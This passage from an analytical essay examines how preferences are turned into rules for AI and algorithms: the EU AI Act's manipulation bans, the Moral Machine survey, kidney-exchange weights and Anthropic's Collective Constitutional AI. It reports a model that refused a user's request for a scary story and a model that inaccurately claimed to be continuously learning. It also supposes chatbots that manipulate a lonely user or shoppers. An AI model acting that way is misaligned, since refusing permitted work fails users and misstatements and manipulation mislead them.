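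The meaning of "otherwise" is also unclear. The comparison could be with an evening without the plea or with a year without any pleas. By now the man may want the chatbot's company so much that he would stay tonight even if it wished him good night. Removing tonight's plea would then change nothing, although a year of such messages may have changed him a great deal. This is the problem of influenceable preferences, and the law has no formula for it either. The Commission partly addresses it by counting effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and by accepting that harm from addiction-like behaviour may come later. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed going further by extending "behaviour" to include preferences.

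### The average consumer

An authority also needs to know whose decision-making to examine, since some people ignore a plea that keeps others awake. For this, the Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that most practices are unfair under the directive only if they cause the "average consumer" to make a decision about a transaction that she would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

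Judges and officials decide for themselves how the average consumer, a reasonably careful person, would typically react, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. The test isn't statistical, so nobody has to show that a practice would mislead a certain percentage of shoppers. The standard is a compromise between protecting consumers and leaving businesses free to trade, and it doesn't require advertisers to plan for the most gullible reader.

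Psychologists have long objected that careful people also make predictable mistakes. In November 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case that raised this objection. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had offered personal loans together with insurance unrelated to the loans. The Italian competition authority objected, partly because of framing, which means that people tend to choose differently depending on how options are presented. Customers who see the two products together may assume they need the insurance to get the loan. An Italian court asked whether the average consumer should reflect only *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks, or also research on bounded rationality, which studies how people decide with limited attention and information.

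Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2024) points out that the court avoided both terms. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025) summarises the court's answer: reasonably well-informed people can still have cognitive biases, so authorities may take biases into account. But not every risk of a bias amounts to a material distortion of behaviour, so an authority can't rely on framing alone.

Legal scholars disagree about how much the ruling changes. Hinrichs and De Hert, in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call it a "cautious update" that leaves the benchmark fundamentally as it was. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, thinks it allows courts to construct the average consumer differently, though his commentary is partly critical. Both readings are possible because the court added biases to the model without saying how strong they are. A judge still has to decide whether an average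 consumer who is circumspect but also susceptible to framing would buy the insurance.

The Commission cites *Compass Banca* in its guidelines and adapts the standard to AI. When a system affects a group, authorities should consider the average individual within the targeted group. The choice of group could decide the companion app case. An average adult might laugh at the plea and go to bed, but an average member of a group of lonely, heavy users might not, so defining the group more narrowly strengthens the case against the company.

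When a chatbot adapts its pleas to each user, the group can be a single person. The Commission then allows authorities to ask whether the system could undermine the autonomy of a specific individual, rather than that of the average person. This is its clearest departure from the consumer standard, and it is based on the article's reference to the behaviour of "a person". In another respect, the AI Act is harder to use than consumer law, because it requires significant harm and the directive does not.

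### What critics attacked and what remains

Some well-known criticisms apply to texts that never became law. Tegan Cohen (2023) wrote about the Commission's original draft, whose manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques. She argued that both bans only partly addressed the real danger, which is that machine learning can find and exploit weaknesses in how any individual makes decisions. The draft also treated everyone outside a few vulnerable groups as not vulnerable.

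The legislature met some of these objections. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended effects, financial harm, and vulnerability due to a person's social or economic situation. But it keeps the division that Cohen criticised and adds one more group to the protected side.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* worked from the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act, which contained the informed-decision test but did not define it. The paper proposed four requirements: the person understands the matter, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands the AI's influence. The Commission's later definition is similar but leaves out freedom from manipulation. That seems sensible, because otherwise every manipulative technique would impair informed decisions by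 definition, and the test would no longer exclude anything.

Behavioural scientists have a deeper objection, which also applies to the final text. The guidelines use psychology to describe how manipulation exploits biases and emotional weaknesses, but the article measures the damage by whether a person can still make an informed decision. Often the person already has the information. The man with the companion knows the risks of staying up, as many smokers know the risks of smoking. Recital 29 helps with people who cannot resist, but it gives no way to distinguish them from people who could resist and don't want to.

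EU Law Analysis (2025) asks when an advert in ChatGPT exploits a psychological vulnerability, and whether the law can reasonably draw lines between vulnerabilities when users treat chatbots as confidants. If most people tend to trust a machine that talks like a friend, the average person is vulnerable in this way too.

The harm threshold also excludes small losses that add up. Suppose a shopping assistant manipulates 10 million people into spending €2 each on something they don't want. Together they lose €20 million, but nobody suffers significant harm, and the Commission requires a material and significant effect on individuals in each case. Consumer law might still apply, and so might the Digital Services Act, which prohibits manipulative interface design on online platforms.

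Defenders of a general standard can answer much of this. A company can test a product on ordinary users before launch, but it can't know every future customer's weaknesses. If the law judged each message by its effect on the most susceptible reader, companies could not tell in advance what was legal. With fines this high, that uncertainty would be a serious burden. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. A general standard also avoids treating adults as incapable. A regulator who could stop a chatbot from asking a lonely man to stay would be close to deciding how long he may talk to it. The paternalism objection to overruling a thumbs-up would then apply to a decision the state can enforce.

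The paternalism argument is the stronger of the two. The standard offers less certainty than its defenders suggest, because nearly every element requires a case-by-case assessment, and the Future of Privacy Forum finds some of them highly subjective. The case for using an average person also depends on everybody seeing more or less the same thing, as they do with a poster or a loan offer. A companion chatbot writes different messages for each user and can learn which ones work on that user. If a provider's system can adapt to a user's loneliness, the provider can't easily claim that nobody could have been expected to take that loneliness into account.

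### Categories in place of elicitation

The Act gives extra protection to categories of people who plainly don't fit the model of the informed decision-maker. The Commission explains that children and other vulnerable people have a reduced capacity to make informed decisions, so the vulnerability ban doesn't include the informed-decision test. Authorities can check a category such as age quickly, and the person doesn't have to prove a private weakness. But categories are crude, so a confident 17-year-old gets the extra protection while a recently widowed man of 50 has to rely on the manipulation ban.

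Nobody asks the people in these categories what they value or whether they want the protection. To aggregate interests when they negotiated the text, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to weigh those of lonely users, advertisers and software companies against one another. That relied on the comparability assumption, even though no one wrote down the weights. Voters can hold their representatives responsible for the result, which they can't do with a reward model, but in both cases they can't inspect the trade-offs in much detail.

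The European Commission has since asked whether the list of bans is long enough. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a consultation in mid-2025 that drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and five from consumer organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional bans. The Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list. This is a particularly weak form of the revelation assumption, because the consultation was mainly about other parts of the Act and many who skipped the question may have had no opinion.

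### Enforcement and amendments up to October 2026

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but according to the Commission's report, the rules for enforcing them apply from 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anybody with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Member states were supposed to designate these authorities by August 2025, but in May 2026 the Commission wrote that the process was still under way. It also noted a lack of practical experience with the bans. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices for now.

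Companion chatbots came up repeatedly in the consultation. The Commission thinks the two bans may already cover the most harmful ones, and that it should monitor the rest and collect evidence. It took the same position on addictive design. The law as it applies to the man in the example has therefore not changed since February 2025.

The Commission did find one gap when it examined 3,791 reported AI incidents. In some of them, people had used AI to make sexual images of real people, including children. The Commission's 2025 guidelines had listed the generation of child abuse material among the examples of serious harm under the vulnerability ban. But in 2026 it concluded that neither ban covers systems that make such images, because they don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. Both bans require the harm to result from somebody's distorted behaviour.

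The legislature closed this gap with the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, it adds two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers child sexual abuse material. The other, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. An authority applying that ban has to find out whether the person in the image agreed, which is much easier to establish than what a lonely man would otherwise have done.

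## Surveys on whose life to save: the Moral Machine and kidney exchange

European lawmakers decided how to protect vulnerable people without asking them what protection they wanted, but some researchers have asked the public to supply moral rules for machines. In June 2016, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail.

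### Forty million forced choices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor has to click on one of the two outcomes.

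Each session has 13 dilemmas, with two testing each of six factors (gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives) and one entirely random. The site also varies whether the car has to swerve, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, or roughly 75% to 25% in a direct choice between the two. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, and they ranked criminals below dogs.

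These averages can hide how few people hold a preference. Suppose 20% of visitors always spare an executive over a homeless person, while the other 80% think status is irrelevant and in effect choose at random. The executive survives in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of cases and the homeless person in 40%, a difference of 0.20. Because the site gave visitors no way to object to the comparison, the data would show a preference for high status that four out of five of them reject.

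Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Visitors in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

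People chose to visit the site, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues think the visitors resemble the internet-connected people who are likely to use driverless cars first, and they warn policymakers against treating the data as the final word. The dilemmas are also unrealistic because visitors know exactly who everyone is and who will die, while a real car would have to work with probabilities.

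### An election among models

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used the Moral Machine data to build a model of each visitor and counted the models' predictions as votes, because a car can't poll people in the moment before a crash. The method is intended as a last resort, for cases where there is no technical solution and the law doesn't settle what the car should do.

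Their data contained 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls involved or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and fitted a weight for each feature to each person's choices. A person's score for an outcome x is w·x, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The probability that she prefers x to z is

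P(x beats z) = Φ(w·x − w·z)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, S-shaped like the σ of the Bradley–Terry model. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single set, and the car chooses the outcome with the highest score. They proved that Borda, Copeland and other common voting rules would all accept this choice, so the designer doesn't have to decide which rule is best.

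The rules agree only because the voters' scores are averaged first. Suppose two voters score swerving 1 point above staying on course, and a third scores it 3 points below. The average is −1/3, so the car stays on course. But the models predict that the first two voters would each choose swerving 84% of the time and the third almost never, so swerving would win a vote with 56%. As in RLHF, averaging treats people who click more consistently as feeling more strongly, which again relies on the comparability assumption.

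Such conflicts were rare in the real data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. But this only compares the averaged model with the individual models, which may misrepresent people's preferences. The typical person had made only 14 comparisons, and a model with 23 weights can usually fit any 14 answers perfectly, even random clicks. In a simulation with just 10 features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time.

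Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few, but expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. A bias that most visitors share would not cancel out. They also describe a more careful application with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

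Researchers still use the Moral Machine data to test voting rules. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set of weights per country and treats each country as a single voter. Among the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues grouped, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. With one vote per country, a respondent in the smallest sample would have over 4,000 times as much influence as one in the largest. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also used countries as voters, and it cautions that its results don't justify using such models to automate moral reasoning.

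### The German rule against personal distinctions

In June 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules for self-driving cars. The transport minister had appointed the commission's 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, which agrees with the Moral Machine results. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, even a popular one. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the federal government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the rules.

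The commission bases the prohibition on human dignity, citing a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state must not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would degrade them to mere instruments. Yet the commission also says in rule 9 that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It reconciles the two by considering the moment of programming, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, then at that moment it is in the interest of everyone, including the people it later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

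Suppose cars face 100 dilemmas a year, each between killing three people and killing one. Choosing at random would kill 200 people on average, while minimising deaths would kill 100. If everyone is equally likely to be in either group, everyone's risk falls by half. But a cyclist who always rides alone is always in the group of one, so her risk in such a dilemma rises from 50% to 100%. A rule that minimises deaths therefore passes the commission's test only if people's positions on the road are roughly interchangeable. A rule that spares the young fails it, because it protects children by shifting the risk to pensioners.

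The commission found it reasonable for a car to minimise deaths when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many it can save, but its members could not reach full agreement.

### When a preference should not become a rule

Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion. But they warn that a government giving children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. People may also refuse to buy cars whose rules they find repugnant. These are good reasons for a government to find out what people prefer, but they don't show that it should turn those preferences into rules.

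The authority assumption is most plausible when people choose between risks they all share. It is much weaker when a majority decides how much other people's lives are worth, since pensioners can't outvote everyone else on whether to spare pensioners. Preferences can also reflect existing injustice. If a carmaker copied the local preference for high-status people, poor pedestrians would be at the greatest disadvantage in countries where inequality is already high.

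Critics can reply that this lets 14 appointees overrule millions of people, and the commission itself acknowledges that the constitutional principle it follows is controversial among lawyers and philosophers. But the commission gave reasons that others can challenge, while the survey respondents gave none, and democracies often protect individual rights from majorities. The case for the prohibition seems obviously strong for gender and status, but it is harder to make for age. A child has more years to lose than a pensioner, and everyone who is old has been young, so an age rule could treat people equally over a whole life. The commission's risk test still counts against such a rule, because today's pensioners would face the added risk without having been favored when they were young.

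### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A carmaker can avoid ranking people by leaving personal features out of the program. Avoiding it is harder in kidney allocation, because there are too few kidneys and waiting patients may die. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. Finding the best combination of swaps is too complex to do by hand, so exchanges in several countries use algorithms. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) write in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that most of these exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets in an opaque and improvised way.

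The team tried to get the weights from the public. They first asked 100 people online to name four patient features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as a feature to consider and 10 times as one to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour had 53 mentions for and 5 against, general health had 44 for and 9 against, and having dependants had 18 for and 5 against. The team kept only the top three.

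They then gave each feature two values, which made eight possible patients, and asked another 289 people to choose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs. As in RLHF, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, here in the form P(i beats j) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). The last column of the table lists evenly spaced alternative weights, which they used to check how much the exact values mattered.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Fitted score p | Equal-step weight |
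|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
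| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those with that many transplants. The public had no say in this order of priorities. Freedman and colleagues never asked whether one favoured patient should come before two others, so they thought it inappropriate to use the scores for such decisions.

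Suppose Ana has blood type A and her donor has type B. Ben and Carl both have type B, and each has a donor with type A. Ana can swap with Ben or with Carl, so either way two patients get a kidney and one doesn't. Ana is 30 and rarely drank, Ben is 30 and drank heavily, and Carl is 70 and rarely drank. None of them has any other major health problems. Their scores add up to 1.000 + 0.103 = 1.103 for Ana and Ben, and 1.000 + 0.070 = 1.070 for Ana and Carl, so Ana swaps with Ben.

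The model predicts that 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070), or 60%, of participants would choose Ben. The other 40% have no influence on the outcome, so in 100 ties like this one, patients like Ben would get all 100 kidneys.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each. The standard and new algorithms both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard one matched every kind of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of this difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Under the new algorithm, a 70-year-old drinker with type O blood would be much less likely to be matched, while one with an easily matched blood type would have about the same chance as before.

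Noothigattu and colleagues objected that the scores measure how often people choose a patient, not the benefit of treating him. If 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, saving the young patient need not be nine times as valuable. In principle, this difference can change who is treated. In a tie between treating the top and bottom patients in the table and treating two young light drinkers with cancer in remission, the fitted scores favour the first pair by 1.003 to 0.472, while the equal-step weights favour the second by 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, however, the two sets of weights produced almost the same matches, so the order of the patients mattered much more than the exact scores.

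The team presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using the weights in a real exchange. A real policy would need finer age categories than 30 and 70, medical advice on how skin cancer in remission affects survival, and the involvement of patients, donors and surgeons.

### The same question ten times

Both projects assume that a person has a fixed set of weights and that her answers reveal it. The Moral Machine can't test this because a visitor almost never sees the same dilemma twice out of about 26 million possible ones. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested it by repeating kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose between two patients 60 times. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repetition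 harder to notice. They ran two studies, the first with 30 participants and the second with 82.

For each repeated pair, the team measured how often a person gave her more frequent answer. These are the results of the second study, in which each repeated pair appeared twice per session:

| Type of pair | Agreement between people | Average stability within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
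| Three controversial pairs | 52.9% to 71.9% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial questions about 10–18% of the time. This rate varied widely between people. For the most evenly divided pair, average stability was 86.4% with a standard deviation of 14.4 points, which implies that two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five.

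Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. The team excluded sessions in which people failed an attention check, and participants used the "go back" button in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. People's answers were less stable on questions they found difficult and when they took longer to respond, though the median time for a controversial pair was only six or seven seconds.

Some instability in a person's choices is compatible with noisy rationality. If she consistently values one patient 1.8 points above another, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose the first patient 86% of the time. A more serious problem for the agent model is that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions about the same person. She may have changed how she weighed the features between sessions, in which case there is no single set of weights to find. Boerstler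 and colleagues mainly studied individuals, so the average of a large group could still be stable.

People may also decide in ways that no set of weights can represent. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) approached kidney allocation through semi-structured online interviews with 20 members of the public, and warns that a model that leaves out how people decide can be less accurate and lose their trust. Imagine that an interviewee explains her rule. She gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years of life, but if the difference is five years or less, she chooses whoever has waited longer. Now consider three patients:

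| Patient | Years gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

She chooses B over A and C over B because of the waiting time, but A over C because of the ten-year difference. Her choices form a cycle, so no scores can reproduce them, even though her rule is sensible and she follows it perfectly. A fitted model would treat at least one of her answers as an error. An interviewer could ask her what she would do with all three.

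### Better ways to ask

Repeating questions is the most direct correction, since it shows which answers are stable enough to use, but it requires many choices from each participant. Boerstler and colleagues asked for up to 600 per person to get repeated answers on six pairs. Active learning, in which a program picks each question to reduce the uncertainty in its estimates, can lower the number. But *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that the effectiveness of active learning depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much people's preferences and answers vary. The program may also keep asking about close cases, where people's answers are least stable.

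The survey could also offer an "undecided" button or a coin toss. If many people chose either option for Ben and Carl, the algorithm could treat the two as equal and draw lots. Over 100 such ties, each type of patient would get about 50 kidneys. A lottery weighted by the survey would give Ben's type about 60. Either seems fairer than giving all 100 to one type because of a 60% majority. The standard algorithm doesn't guarantee this fairness, because who wins a tie depends on details of the software. An "undecided" answer can also mean several things. One person may think the patients have equal claims, another may need more information, and a third may object to ranking patients at all. Separate buttons would help but would slow the survey down.

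If the Moral Machine had let participants choose the features, as Freedman and colleagues did, it would not have measured a preference for executives that most visitors might not want anyone to use. Most participants in the kidney study did not consider race acceptable, so race never entered the comparisons. But this method again lets the majority decide, this time which features are relevant, and ten people had said the policy should ignore age. Leaving out a feature also doesn't remove everything that correlates with it. Drinking habits, for example, may differ between social groups.

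Asking for rules as well as cases would reveal contradictions. Someone might say that age should never count and then choose the younger patient nine times out of ten. The survey can't determine whether she should change her rule or her choices, but it can show her the conflict and let her decide. The Moral Machine came close to this by letting visitors correct its summary of how much each factor mattered to them after a session, but Awad and colleagues did not analyse those corrections. Rules are also limited because people easily agree on "minimise harm" until they have to apply it to Ben and Carl.

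### Compared with a committee

The best defence of these surveys is that somebody has to set the weights anyway, and there is no obvious reason why committee members' intuitions about Ben and Carl should be more stable than anyone else's. With the survey, anyone can at least read the eight scores, object to the one for heavy drinkers, and run the simulation to find out that most of the harm falls on patients with blood type O.

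This is a good argument against a committee that works in secret, but a weaker one against a committee that explains its decisions. The German commission published its reasons and admitted where its members disagreed. A committee can also ask a doctor about the prognosis for skin cancer, which the participants in an online survey could not do. An accountable body can combine the two approaches by deciding which features are permissible and using a survey to help weigh them.

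The claim about stability is still only a plausible guess. Boerstler and colleagues recruited their participants from an online panel, so their results don't show how a transplant committee would answer. Giving committee members the same six pairs for two weeks would be an inexpensive way to find out.

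## Two AI developers ask the public: Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025

Companies that write rules for chatbots face the same choice between a committee and a survey. In 2023, Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, with a constitution that its employees had put together, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year it also asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative, and trained a model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers, then used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec.

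### Drafting a constitution on Polis

Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The team relied on the company's tools for tracking demographics, so it could not also match participants by race.

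People also had to pass a screening test, because pilot runs without one had produced a lot of nonsense. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The team assumed that the test would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people who had heard of ChatGPT and didn't care about it could not take part, although the chatbot's rules might affect them too.

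The participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements and can add their own. Christopher Small and colleagues, who described the platform in 2021, explain that the software favours showing each person new statements and those likely to build consensus or reveal where that person stands among the others.

The team wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant, although the paper reports an average of 34.

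The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed those that were duplicate, hateful, incomprehensible, irrelevant or technically impossible, leaving only 275. One rejected statement said the AI should report illegal activity, which the chatbot had no means of doing. But whether a chatbot should report its users is also a question about values, and the moderators' decision removed that question from consideration.

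### Group-aware consensus

The team could have kept the most popular statements, but it used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first arranges participants' votes in a table, reduces the table to two dimensions and looks for clusters of people who vote alike. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the team removed invalid participants. Each statement then gets this score:

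score = product over groups of (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates the probability that a random member of the group agrees. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same measure, explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to 1/2 when nobody has voted. They hardly matter once there are many votes, so the table leaves them out. Suppose there are groups of 700 and 300 people, and everybody votes on three statements:

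| Statement | Support in the group of 700 | Support in the group of 300 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.285 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| C | 43% | 100% | 60% | 0.43 |

A is the most popular statement, but it loses to B because most of the smaller group doesn't support it. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, designed the measure this way to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Even a small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it. As a result, votes have unequal weight. For B, one more agreement would raise the score by 0.6/300 in the smaller group and by 0.6/700 in the larger one, so each member of the smaller group has more than twice as much influence.

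Ranking C above B is harder to justify, because most of the larger group doesn't support C. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Structure of Bridging* to show that the product favors equal numbers of supporters in each group (here 300 and 300), not equal rates of support. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its lowest rate of support in any group, which would rank B first with 0.60, then C with 0.43 and A with 0.30.

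Their main criticism is that Polis relies on a single division of participants into groups. Suppose 10% of participants firmly oppose a statement and everyone else supports it. If the opponents are spread evenly across two groups, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which was high enough for Anthropic's public constitution. If the software had put them in their own group, the score would have been close to zero. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the procedure as a kind of majority rule. That is an unfair description of a measure under which A loses to B, but an accurate one for minorities that the software doesn't detect.

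Groups are difficult to detect when most votes are missing. Participants each voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, or roughly one in seven. According to Blair and colleagues, Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, so most of the values used to determine the groups would have been averages. They propose dividing participants repeatedly, each time into those who approve and those who disapprove of one statement, and averaging the scores over all the divisions. In their tests, rankings produced this way were much less sensitive to missing votes.

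### From statements to a trained model

The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements, because they expected the training to work best with a similar document. The cut-off score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in both groups.

That standard is demanding, but the scores were noisy because each statement received only about 139 votes on average, perhaps 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. A statement that exactly 85% of each group supported would score below 0.67 or above 0.78 about a third of the time. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so chance probably decided whether some statements became principles.

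After merging similar statements, the team had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (October 2023) acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that the team wasn't sure it had made the right choice.

The team then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording can weaken a prohibition. Participants had written that AI should never control humans, but the corresponding principle is to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", so a domineering response can still be chosen if both are domineering.

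Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses these instructions to replace some human judgements. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and another model, the grader, picks the one that better fits a principle. The grader's picks are added to human comparisons of how helpful responses are, and the rest works as in RLHF. Principles now have the role of annotators. The public was not asked how to trade one principle off against another, and where principles conflict, the reward model combines them much as it combines people's preferences, by Borda count in the ideal case.

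Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human comparisons, the prompts and the random seeds. Anthropic later thought that using the same prompts had probably been a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. For example, a principle about people with disabilities has little effect if the grader never sees a prompt where it is relevant.

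The engineers' decisions also mattered. Early versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate previous responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training. Participants did not vote on this change, which made the models usable rather than irritating.

### What the public's principles changed

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The trained models were also similar. The table uses Elo points, a rating scale known from chess, to summarise how often human raters preferred each model, with an existing Claude model set at zero.

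| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

A gap of 22 points means the higher-scoring model wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gap only just statistically significant. It is also unclear which model did better, because they label the row "harmfulness" in their table, call it harmlessness in the text, and then interpret it as a difference in helpfulness.

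The models differed most consistently on a test of social bias, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, though Anthropic called the difference "clear but small". The experiment had only one model per constitution, so it can't rule out that any other list of friendly principles would have had the same effect.

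The public model's answers to opinion surveys resembled those of Americans slightly less than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. This is probably because it refused to give an opinion more often, in line with the principles about impartiality. People can want a chatbot to stay out of politics without wanting it to share their views, so similarity to public opinion is a poor test of whether a model does what the public asked for.

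Some individual answers suggest that training a model on a short statement can have unintended effects. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". Asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the standard one began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. The people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary were probably not thinking of requests for scary stories. Another principle favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. The public model answered that it was continuously learning, while the standard model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge was fixed by its training.

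These are selected examples, and neither team measured how closely the model followed its principles overall. In early 2025, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The public may have had more influence than the small differences suggest, or most of the public model's behaviour may have come from training that both models shared.

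The constitution also has principles that are hard to disagree with and hard to apply, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that highly ambiguous statements did not win over the opposing group in the Polis conversations it analysed, which suggests that vagueness doesn't help a statement under a measure that rewards agreement between groups. But few people oppose good qualities, so this finding doesn't rule out that some vague principles passed because nobody objected to them.

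### Rankings for the Model Spec

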